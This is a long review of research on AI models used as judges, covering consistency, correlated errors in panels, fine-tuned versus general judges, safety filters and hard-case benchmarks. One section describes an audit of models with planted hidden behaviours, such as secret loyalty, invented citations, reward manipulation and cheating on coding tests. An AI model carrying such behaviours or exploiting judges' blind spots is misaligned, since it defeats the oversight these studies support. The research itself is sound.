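*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers to a set of prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2 percent of the prompts. Such unstable verdicts are often acceptable for finding out which of two models is better on average, but not for deciding whether a particular response is safe.

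Averaging repeated scores does not reduce bias. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92 percent. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and were about 23 and 10 points too high. Exact repeats are also easier for a model that uses only a few different scores, as they are for a wine judge who gives every wine 84 points.

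### Noticing changes that matter

A judge that ignores order, layout and tone might also ignore content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by editing sentences that made scientific claims. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or clause order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. It should have changed when an edit made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins" or by deleting "may".

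Language models wrote and screened the edits, but three people decided which ones strengthened a sentence's claim. They saw both versions without knowing which was the original. This check kept 246 edits that mattered and 96 that did not, out of 478. Seven AI judges, from different model families than the models that prepared the edits, then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for each judge's grades so that at least 90 percent of the edits that did not matter left its verdict unchanged.

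On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5 percent of the irrelevant edits but changed for only 31.9 percent of the meaningful ones. The table shows four of the judges. The last column shows each judge's agreement with itself when it graded again.

| Judge | Verdict unchanged after irrelevant edits | Verdict changed after meaningful edits | Agreement on regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 0.41 |
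| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 0.97 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most meaningful changes of the seven judges but was the least repeatable. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grades almost perfectly but missed nine out of ten changes, so anyone choosing between the two on repeatability alone would have picked the worse judge. Seven judges are too few to establish a pattern, and a judge that uses more of the scale has more room to vary between repeats.

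The strict cut-off accounts for some of the missed changes. The signal detection measure used for the pathologists allows for this:

*d′* = z(0.319) − z(0.055) = 1.13

A judge that could not tell the two kinds of edit apart would score 0. The judges could therefore distinguish them to some extent, and meaningful edits changed their verdicts nearly six times as often as irrelevant ones. A looser cut-off would have caught more of the meaningful edits but also produced more false alarms.

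All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim had been made broader than when it had been made more confident. Strengthening a word such as "some" to "all" changed 45 percent of verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed only 21 percent. Both kinds of edit changed sentence length by similar amounts, so the size of the edit is unlikely to explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether judges ignore length. They dropped the edits that padded a sentence or added detail because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these changed its claim. Most of the seven judges were also small, cheap models, and the strongest models may detect more.

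Chen and colleagues also report that a simple program could predict 67 percent of MT-Bench's human votes using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. A judge can therefore agree with many of those votes without assessing the content of the answers.

### What extra judges add

Averaging the scores of 28 Chopin jurors works well to the extent that the jurors' errors are independent. Averaging the scores of a panel of AI judges helps much less if the judges make the same mistakes.

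Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (51.2 percent of the time) or exactly two are (38.4 percent), which adds up to 89.6 percent. Now suppose that the three share a single verdict on 70 percent of items and vote independently on the rest. Each judge is still right 80 percent of the time, but the correlation between any two judges' errors is now 0.7. The majority's accuracy is:

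0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 89.6 = 82.9 percent

The two extra judges add about 3 points instead of nearly 10. Nine independent judges would reach 98 percent, but nine judges this correlated would reach only 85 percent.

The Chopin jurors' rankings correlated at about 0.6, which is good if the jurors heard the same differences in quality, but correlated errors could also produce that agreement. To measure correlated errors, researchers need to know the right answers, and nobody knows them for a piano competition.

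*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested juries formed by running one model several times at temperature 0.7. The test set was LLMBar, 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. The correlation between the votes' errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, a single vote was right 46.3 percent of the time, a majority of three 47.5 percent and a majority of five 48.2 percent.

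That last example illustrates the problem poorly. The judge was right less than half the time, so adding independent votes would have made the majority less accurate, and five would have been right only about 43 percent of the time. The two-point gain on 419 pairs could also be chance. The results across all the single-model juries are better evidence. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that used the measured correlation were typically off by 0.8.

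Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. More accurate judges were still sensitive to the order of the answers. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

A standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

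Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator grows with the panel because every new judge shares errors with all the others. The result can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many judges there are.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
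| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Judges built on models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39 on the main dataset, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The correct answer was defined as the majority vote of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

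Kohli also found that the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel on three datasets. This isn't a strong argument for using one judge, because Kohli identified the best one after seeing the results. It was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so a developer without labelled examples wouldn't know which to choose. A panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

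More capable judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. One plausible reason is that good judges get the easy items right, so most of their errors are on the same difficult or badly labelled ones. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for weaker models, the correlation between strong models hardly changed, but that adjustment would miss items that are difficult only for strong models.

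The errors of strong and weak models were more independent of each other. Adding five open-weight judges to six stronger ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough, and the formula for the effective number ignores accuracy.

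Ignoring shared errors can also make weak evidence look conclusive. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of responses. The difference between the two sets of responses was statistically significant when each of the 1,000 votes counted as a separate observation (z = 2.03), but not when each pair counted as one observation (z = 1.52). The two methods disagreed in this way in up to 28 percent of the comparisons the researchers tried.

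Judges on a panel can also discuss an item before deciding. Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision when a weak model debated a strong one, but by no more than 5 when the two were well matched. One weak model reached 89.7 percent when paired with GLM-5.1, which scored 90.0 percent on its own, so the debate may have just replaced the weak model's verdicts with the strong one's. The software also recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, which may have exaggerated the gains. As with the panels that discussed grant applications, agreement among the judges is not evidence that their answer is right.

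### Three AI judges and three law students

AI judges on a panel can agree with one another more than human judges do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students trained in the court's case law rated the analyses, and so did GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The raters also saw the court's own reasoning.

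| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Three AI judges | Three law students |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of each step | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Conciseness of the whole analysis | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The AI judges agreed more on comprehensiveness but not on conciseness, where Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores about half a point below the students' average and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost half a point above it. Such differences in severity lower alpha.

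The students' low alpha figures understate how closely they agreed. Their comprehensiveness scores were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, but most were 4 or 5 out of 5. When items are this similar in quality, as the 25 NIH applications were, even small disagreements between raters keep alpha low. The AI judges' comprehensiveness scores were somewhat more spread out, which may have raised their alpha.

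Each AI judge's comprehensiveness scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. An alpha of 0.41 at best is weak support for calling them reliable. They may not be a valid substitute, but the students' ratings are too noisy to prove it. If a single student's reliability is 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23 by the standard formula. Even a judge that matched the students' shared view could be expected to correlate with that average at no more than about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Dividing by this limit to correct for the noise in the students' ratings raises the correlations to between 0.33 and 0.69.

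The AI judges may therefore have been closer to the students' shared view than the raw correlations suggest. All six raters also agreed on the ranking of the three prompts that the researchers had given GPT-5.4. The study would need more annotators, and analyses that differ more in quality, to show how well the AI judges track legal opinion. Having the students rate some analyses twice would also help separate their errors from real differences of opinion about what good legal reasoning looks like.

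## General-purpose models and models trained to judge

Most of the AI judges in the previous section were general-purpose models. A specialised judge model has extra training, which could make it better at judging one kind of item and worse at judging others.

### How developers train a judge

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps for training a judge model. The developer first collects examples, each with an instruction, one or two responses to it, and a verdict from a person or a stronger model such as GPT-4. The developer then designs a prompt template, which fixes whether the judge scores single responses or chooses between two. Finally, the developer fine-tunes a model, training it further until it produces verdicts like those in the examples.

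*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do the last step. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct judgments written by a teacher model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the teacher's incorrect judgments, and trains the model to make the correct ones more likely than the others. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward that depends on its verdict.

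Developers often combine these methods. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, first trained small models to copy the reasoning and scores of a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then applied reinforcement learning. Scores ran from 0 to 9, and the reward was:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − teacher's score)² / 81

A judge that gave 7 to a response the teacher had scored 9 earned 0.95, and an invalid score earned −1. The second stage mainly taught the models to produce readable output, cutting the share of malformed answers from 5–10 percent to less than 1 percent. The judges must therefore have learned about quality mostly by copying the teacher.

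The main argument for training a judge is that a small model costs less to run. It can also run inside a hospital or company that doesn't want to send private data elsewhere. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained judges matched larger models and were less affected by biases such as a preference for long answers. An early example, *JudgeLM* (2023), reported that its largest judge was more consistent than GPT-4, whose judgments it was trained on.

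The argument against training a model to judge is that it learns whatever standards are reflected in its examples. If the people or models behind the examples judged too harshly or gave too much credit for length, the trained model will probably do the same. It may also do badly on items that differ from those it trained on.

### Four trained judges in 2024

Huang and colleagues tested four judges for this second problem. The judges had 7 to 13 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. The table compares each judge with GPT-4 on the test set that the judge's developers built.

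| Test set | Source of the correct labels | Judge trained for it | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (accuracy) | GPT-4 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM (accuracy) | People | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J (agreement) | People | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus (correlation) | GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that trained judges do very well in their own domain and sometimes surpass GPT-4. The table gives this limited support, because only Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4, and it did so on a test whose labels GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 was ahead on the two tests with human labels.

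The judges did much worse on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Prometheus had learned to score single responses, and when it had to choose between two, it was right only 25 percent of the time. Scoring each response separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54 percent. When the wrong answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent, the four judges were right on only 17 to 47 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the type of pair, compared with 64 to 77 percent for GPT-4. A score far below the 50 percent expected from guessing means the judge was systematically choosing the answer that looked better.

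Huang and colleagues found that asking Auto-J and Prometheus to judge a particular aspect, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, hardly improved their results over the original prompts. The researchers argue that fine-tuning had turned the models into classifiers for a single task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can't write explanations, on the same examples. It did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model on three of the four test sets.

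The models trained on the same examples also gave very similar answers. On the Prometheus test, the scores of three differently built judges correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98, but with GPT-4's scores at only about 0.63. A panel of judges trained on the same labels would therefore add little, for the same reason that a jury made from repeated runs of one model adds little.

In this study, the trained judges' good results didn't carry over to other tests. The study doesn't show that specialisation itself makes a judge worse than a generalist, because GPT-4 was also a far more capable model.

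Huang and colleagues suggest using both kinds of judge. The trained judge evaluates every item first, and GPT-4 then re-evaluates the half on which the trained judge is least confident. They measured confidence by how concentrated the judge's probabilities were on a few possible words, compared with those of the same model before it was trained to judge. Combining the judges raised JudgeLM's average accuracy on four test sets from 69.7 to 77.5 percent. Using GPT-4 for everything gave 78.9 percent at twice the cost.

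### Better training and broader judges

Developers have since built judges that work on a wider range of tests. For *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers had several strong models discuss pairs of chatbot answers until they agreed or a final judge decided. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to write the whole discussion, playing every speaker. Next, they used reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for a correct verdict, a useful discussion, avoiding needless discussion, and the right format. The model learned the format after about 50 steps, so the software automatically shifted weight to the rewards it was still learning to earn.

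The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks for this judge and some of the models that Qian and colleagues compared it with.

| Model | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| Think-J-32B | Trained judge | 63.7% | 90.5% | 79.8% | 40.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained judge | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
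| JudgePanel, 14B | Trained judge | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |
| JudgePanel, adapted to each benchmark | Trained judge | 77.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 46.7% |

The older trained judges were slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-70B on RewardBench but worse on the other three benchmarks, much as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. JudgePanel was better on all four, and its verdicts were more consistent than most judges' when the two answers swapped places. One of the consistency figures needs checking, because JudgePanel's reported share of RM-Bench pairs judged correctly in both orders is higher than its overall accuracy there, which can't be true of a single set of verdicts.

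Qian and colleagues also report that the training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 86.2 to 91.3 percent on RewardBench and from 72.3 to 87.5 percent on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content. Training on the correct verdicts alone raised the scores to only 87.8 and 76.3 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to reason at length before deciding, rather than from learning which answers people prefer.

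The researchers adapted the judge to each benchmark for the last row of the table, using 200 to 500 examples from related datasets. This added between 1.1 and 3.5 points, a useful gain from so few examples. But because of the adaptation, the last row represents a set of specialists more than one broad judge. It would help to know how a version adapted to one benchmark does on the other three.

The training examples may also have been too easy. The researchers kept only the discussions that reached the same verdict as the human label, about 8,500 out of 20,000. This removes bad reasoning, but probably also many of the hard cases. They filtered the adaptation examples the same way.

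The best general-purpose models remain well ahead on difficult items. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 on a 350-item version of JudgeBench, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94 percent, compared with 78 percent for the adapted JudgePanel. A trained 14-billion-parameter judge suits someone who needs millions of cheap verdicts, but these results are no reason to prefer it for the hardest items.

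A general-purpose model that hasn't been trained to judge can also be much more accurate on some kinds of question than on others. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small general models as judges. The best were right 92 to 97 percent of the time on mathematics but only 76 to 80 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In some model families, the gap between mathematics and general questions was nearly 40 points.

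### Safety classifiers with unfamiliar criteria

Some specialised models, such as Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Granite 3 Guardian, are filters. A chat service can run one on every message to detect unsafe content, and the filter returns a fixed label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) gave these filters criteria that the researchers had devised. They compared four filters and Prometheus 2, a successor to the Prometheus judge above, with Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model about the same size as most of them. The 534 items covered eight tasks, such as detecting harmful behaviour, personal information, phishing, and text that could damage a brand's reputation.

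All five specialised models did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, and the two ShieldGemma models did about as well as random guessing. These results are less worrying for people who rely on such filters because the test included tasks the models were never built for. Their developers trained them to recognise certain kinds of dangerous content, not to follow new instructions. Llama Guard 3, for example, struggled with brand damage, which has little to do with safety. The filters could not attempt two of the tasks at all: judging whether two statements mean the same thing and judging whether an answer is true.

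Prometheus 2's poor performance is harder to excuse, because its developers designed it for custom criteria. But it had to give a yes-or-no verdict, a format it had not been trained on, and it did not get the reference answers it normally relies on.

On tasks closer to its purpose, Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B in four out of six categories. This is weak evidence for specialisation, since Granite would win four or more about a third of the time even if the two models were equally good. The comparison put the specialists at a disadvantage, however, because Qwen2.5 7B was the best small general model rather than a typical one. It was the only general model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass an earlier round of selection, which used part of the same data.

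One person labelled all the items, and people often disagree about what counts as harmful. The study provides good evidence that a safety filter can't replace a general judge, but little evidence about whether a filter is better than a general judge at flagging harmful content.

### The same model before and after training

A fair test of specialisation would compare a generalist and a specialist of the same size in the specialist's own field. The simplest way is to test one model before and after it is trained as a judge. Few studies do this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 healthcare studies used AI judges with no medical specialisation, so most of them couldn't have made the comparison.

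The closest thing to a fair test comes from medicine. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to score clinical answers as physicians do and named the resulting model PrecepTron. They needed physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases per task. The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians' score, with kappa in brackets. The third column shows the most accurate of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on each task.

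| Task | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Best large general model | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Explaining a diagnosis | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Managing a patient's care | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
| Writing consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
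| Diagnosing emergency patients | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) |

Training improved accuracy on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 points, but kappa fell on emergency patients. Accuracy can rise while kappa falls because the two diagnosis tasks, scored 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, count a judge's score as accurate if it is within one point of the physicians'. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be counted as accurate whenever the physicians gave 3, 4 or 5, although its kappa would be zero.

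Buckley and colleagues saw this problem during training. Most of the physicians' scores were high, so a model could do well by learning to give high scores. The researchers prevented this by repeating the examples with rarer scores. Without that step, kappa on the consultation notes dropped from 0.72 to 0.51, while accuracy hardly changed. Training a judge mostly on good answers risks making it less able to recognise bad ones.

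The comparison with the large general models is less fair, because those models were given only the scoring rubric, whereas PrecepTron also learned from the physicians' scores. Much of the difference may come from how severely the models score. On explaining a diagnosis, physicians and Gemini both gave an average of 74 percent of the available points, and Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68 percent of responses. GPT-5 and Claude averaged 59 and 57 percent, and agreed with the physicians on only 30 and 28 percent of responses. In the score model, their offsets alone were large enough to put a typical score outside the permitted error of 10 percentage points. Correcting each model's average using the same few examples would have been an easy way to test how much severity mattered.

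Average kappa over the five tasks was 0.63 for Qwen3-32B, 0.74 for PrecepTron and 0.75 for Gemini. Training made a fairly small model about as good as one of the best general models. This does not show that a specialist is better than every generalist.

PrecepTron is also narrower than a medical specialist. Buckley and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each scoring rubric, except that the two diagnosis tasks shared one. For explaining a diagnosis, they trained on two cases and tested on four. PrecepTron's scores also reflect the preferences of the physicians who scored its training data. The researchers point out that this could be useful, because they could train one judge on generalist physicians' scores and another on specialists' scores, then compare how the two score thousands of answers.

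Citations provide a standard that doesn't depend on a small panel. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would receive more citations. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 58.1 to 77.3 percent and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3's from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent, too close to the larger specialist's score to show which is better on a test of 1,000 pairs. The gains were similar on papers from 2025, after the training period, so the specialists had not just memorised which papers became famous.

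Part of the improvement came from reduced position bias rather than better judgment of science. Tong and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model they tried scored 5.3 percent before training and 61.9 percent afterwards, so it must have lost a strong bias toward one position. The larger models started well above 25 percent, but reduced position bias may also explain some of their improvement.

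*SciImpact* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning improved Qwen3-4B's predictions of scientific impact in every field tested. Liu and colleagues found that training greatly increased Qwen3 models' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B. Because GPT-OSS-120B was both the teacher and the source of the test's correct answers, the experiment shows how well a small judge can imitate a large one, not how well it judges. Liu and colleagues also warn that such scores don't predict how useful a judge will be for training other models.

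These studies give good evidence that training helps a judge on the task it was trained for. They give much less evidence about whether it helps on close cases, because they mostly report averages over easy and hard items together. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, as they were for the NIH grants.

### Newer models and new questions

An AI judge that oversees new models will regularly have to judge answers unlike those it was trained on. Singh and colleagues simulated this by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The older models solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50 percent. Each item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the right verdict was clear.

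They trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for DPO, the only method they also used to continue training the old judge.

| Judge | Change in accuracy on newer answers | Gain from training a new judge on newer answers | Gain from continuing to train the old judge |
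|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 |

The results in the first column could mean that the judges were out of date or that newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. Judges trained on the newer answers usually did slightly better on those than on the older ones, which is evidence against the second explanation. Retraining also helped in all nine cases, and the retrained judges lost little or nothing on the older answers.

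Singh and colleagues found that the judge was less accurate on questions it had never seen than on new answers to questions from its training set in 17 of 18 comparisons. The gap was as large as 10.2 points.

One proposal is to train judges on the questions they are likely to face. This would raise their scores, but perhaps through memory rather than better judgment. Each mathematics problem has only one correct answer, and a judge that remembers it from training can pick the right response without following the argument. Nobody knows the answer in advance for the work that most needs oversight, so accuracy on unseen questions is the more realistic figure.

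The losses on newer answers are small enough that an old judge would still be useful. The gap between the two groups of models was also small by current standards, since all of them came out between June 2024 and March 2025. The gap is much larger when a judge trained in 2025 evaluates a model from late 2026.

### A small judge in a safety audit

In June 2026, a researcher tested whether a specialised judge could help with a whole audit. The experiment used AuditBench, a set of models in which Anthropic researchers had planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as holding a secret loyalty or inventing citations. An investigator based on Claude Sonnet questioned each model and tried to identify its hidden behaviour.

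The researcher gave the investigator a judge that scored responses for signs of misalignment. The judge was based on Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. Its final training used 413 examples, taken from models with four of the hidden behaviours and scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On new transcripts, its scores correlated with Sonnet's at 0.48. Given one transcript that showed a hidden behaviour and one that didn't, it would score the first higher about 77 percent of the time.

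The investigator used the judge in every audit, about seven times on average. In 98 percent of these calls, it had the judge score a single response it had just elicited to test its own theory. It rarely used the judge to decide where to look. After the researcher told it to use the judge early to narrow down the possibilities, the number of calls more than doubled and audits became about 17 percent more expensive.

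In the first small trial of these instructions, the investigator's success rate rose from 48 to 60 percent, but the improvement disappeared in a larger sample. The judge clearly helped the investigator identify one behaviour, in which a model manipulates its own reward, but clearly made it worse at identifying another, a secret loyalty. The investigator was already good at finding the secret loyalty without help, and the judge seems to have led it away from the right answer.

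Both behaviours were among the four in the judge's training data. The researcher concluded that the judge helps only with behaviours it has trained on, and only when the investigator is struggling. That conclusion fits the other evidence on trained judges, but the experiment supports it only weakly. For example, with the judge, success rose by 16 points for invented citations, which it had trained on, and fell by 16 points for cheating on coding tests, which it hadn't. If each figure compares 25 audits with the judge and 25 without, the 32-point difference between the two behaviours is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

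The judge didn't save money either. Running it accounted for at most 0.02 percent of the cost, while the investigator accounted for at least 97 percent and still needed about 40 rounds of questioning per audit with the judge available.

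## Where AI judges fail on hard cases

An AI judge used for oversight has to catch almost correct proofs, medical advice that sounds right but would harm a patient, and responses that only just break a safety rule. These hard cases may be a small share of the items it evaluates, such as 100 of 1,000, in which case they barely affect its average accuracy.

| | Easy items right | Hard items right | Total |
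|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 891 (99%) | 50 (50%) | 94.1% |
| Judge B | 864 (96%) | 75 (75%) | 93.9% |

Judge A has the higher total score, but its yes-or-no verdicts on the hard items are no better than chance. A developer who chose it for its total would get twice as many wrong verdicts on those items as with the other judge. Similarly, the specialist pathologists' advantage on ambiguous skin lesions almost disappeared in an ordinary mix of cases.

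### JudgeBench

One remedy is to test judges only on hard items. For *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan, Zhuang and colleagues took college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems, all with answers that software can check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so differences in style give a judge little help. The researchers also removed answers whose only fault was their format. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

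The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Random guessing would score 25 percent under this rule. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent with a simple prompt and 56.6 percent with one that made it write its own answer first, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing its performance as little better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 percent, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.4 percent.

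Judges have improved a lot since then. When Norman and colleagues ran the test in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer 96.4 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6 percent. These scores are based on one verdict per pair, which is an easier standard than the original rule. GPT-4o scored 66.7 percent by the easier standard. The two newer models rarely changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so they would probably score above 90 percent under the original rule too.

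Much smaller models now do well too. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports 90.9 percent for Qwen 3.6-27B and 93.5 percent for Kimi-K3. Both figures match whole numbers of pairs out of 154, so they probably cover only the knowledge questions, on which GPT-4o had scored 50.6 percent.

JudgeBench is no longer hard for the best judges. Its questions may have been in some judges' training data, because the test has been public since 2024. A judge can also work out the answer itself and pick the response that matches, without finding the mistake in the other.

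A judge may still have trouble recognizing its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy dropped from 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8 percent on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9 percent. The method guarantees some of Claude's drop, because it selects questions that Claude sometimes gets wrong. But the same problem arises when a developer asks a model to check its own work.

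### Nearly correct proofs

Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose and have no final answer that a judge could compare with a reference answer.

On a broad collection of such proofs, a good AI judge does about as well as an expert. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 people who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. They labelled 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Where two of them graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. If each makes independent errors at a rate *p*, then:

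0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives an error rate of about 5 percent. GPT-5's verdicts matched the experts' labels 90.8 percent of the time, so by the same reasoning its error rate would also be about 5 percent.

Results are much worse on proofs that researchers chose because they were hard to judge. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had a model check AI-written proofs repeatedly and kept the plausible ones on which its verdict varied. Experts then labelled 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. The table shows the results for five judges. The fourth column counts only rejections whose explanation agreed with the experts'.

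| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% | 1.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% | 1.53 |

The last column is the signal detection measure used for the pathologists, calculated here from the shares of valid and invalid proofs that each judge accepted.

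These judges differ greatly in how many invalid proofs they accept, but not much in *d′*. Kong and colleagues rank them by a measure that rewards balance between the two kinds of accuracy, on which GPT-5.5 scores 76.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.4. By *d′*, Claude separates valid from invalid proofs about as well as GPT-5.5 but has a lower threshold for accepting a proof. That is still dangerous in a judge whose job is to catch errors, although the threshold may be easier to change than the ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

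GPT-5.5 applies a higher standard, but it rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. About a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation, so someone who used its comments to repair the proof would often fix the wrong thing.

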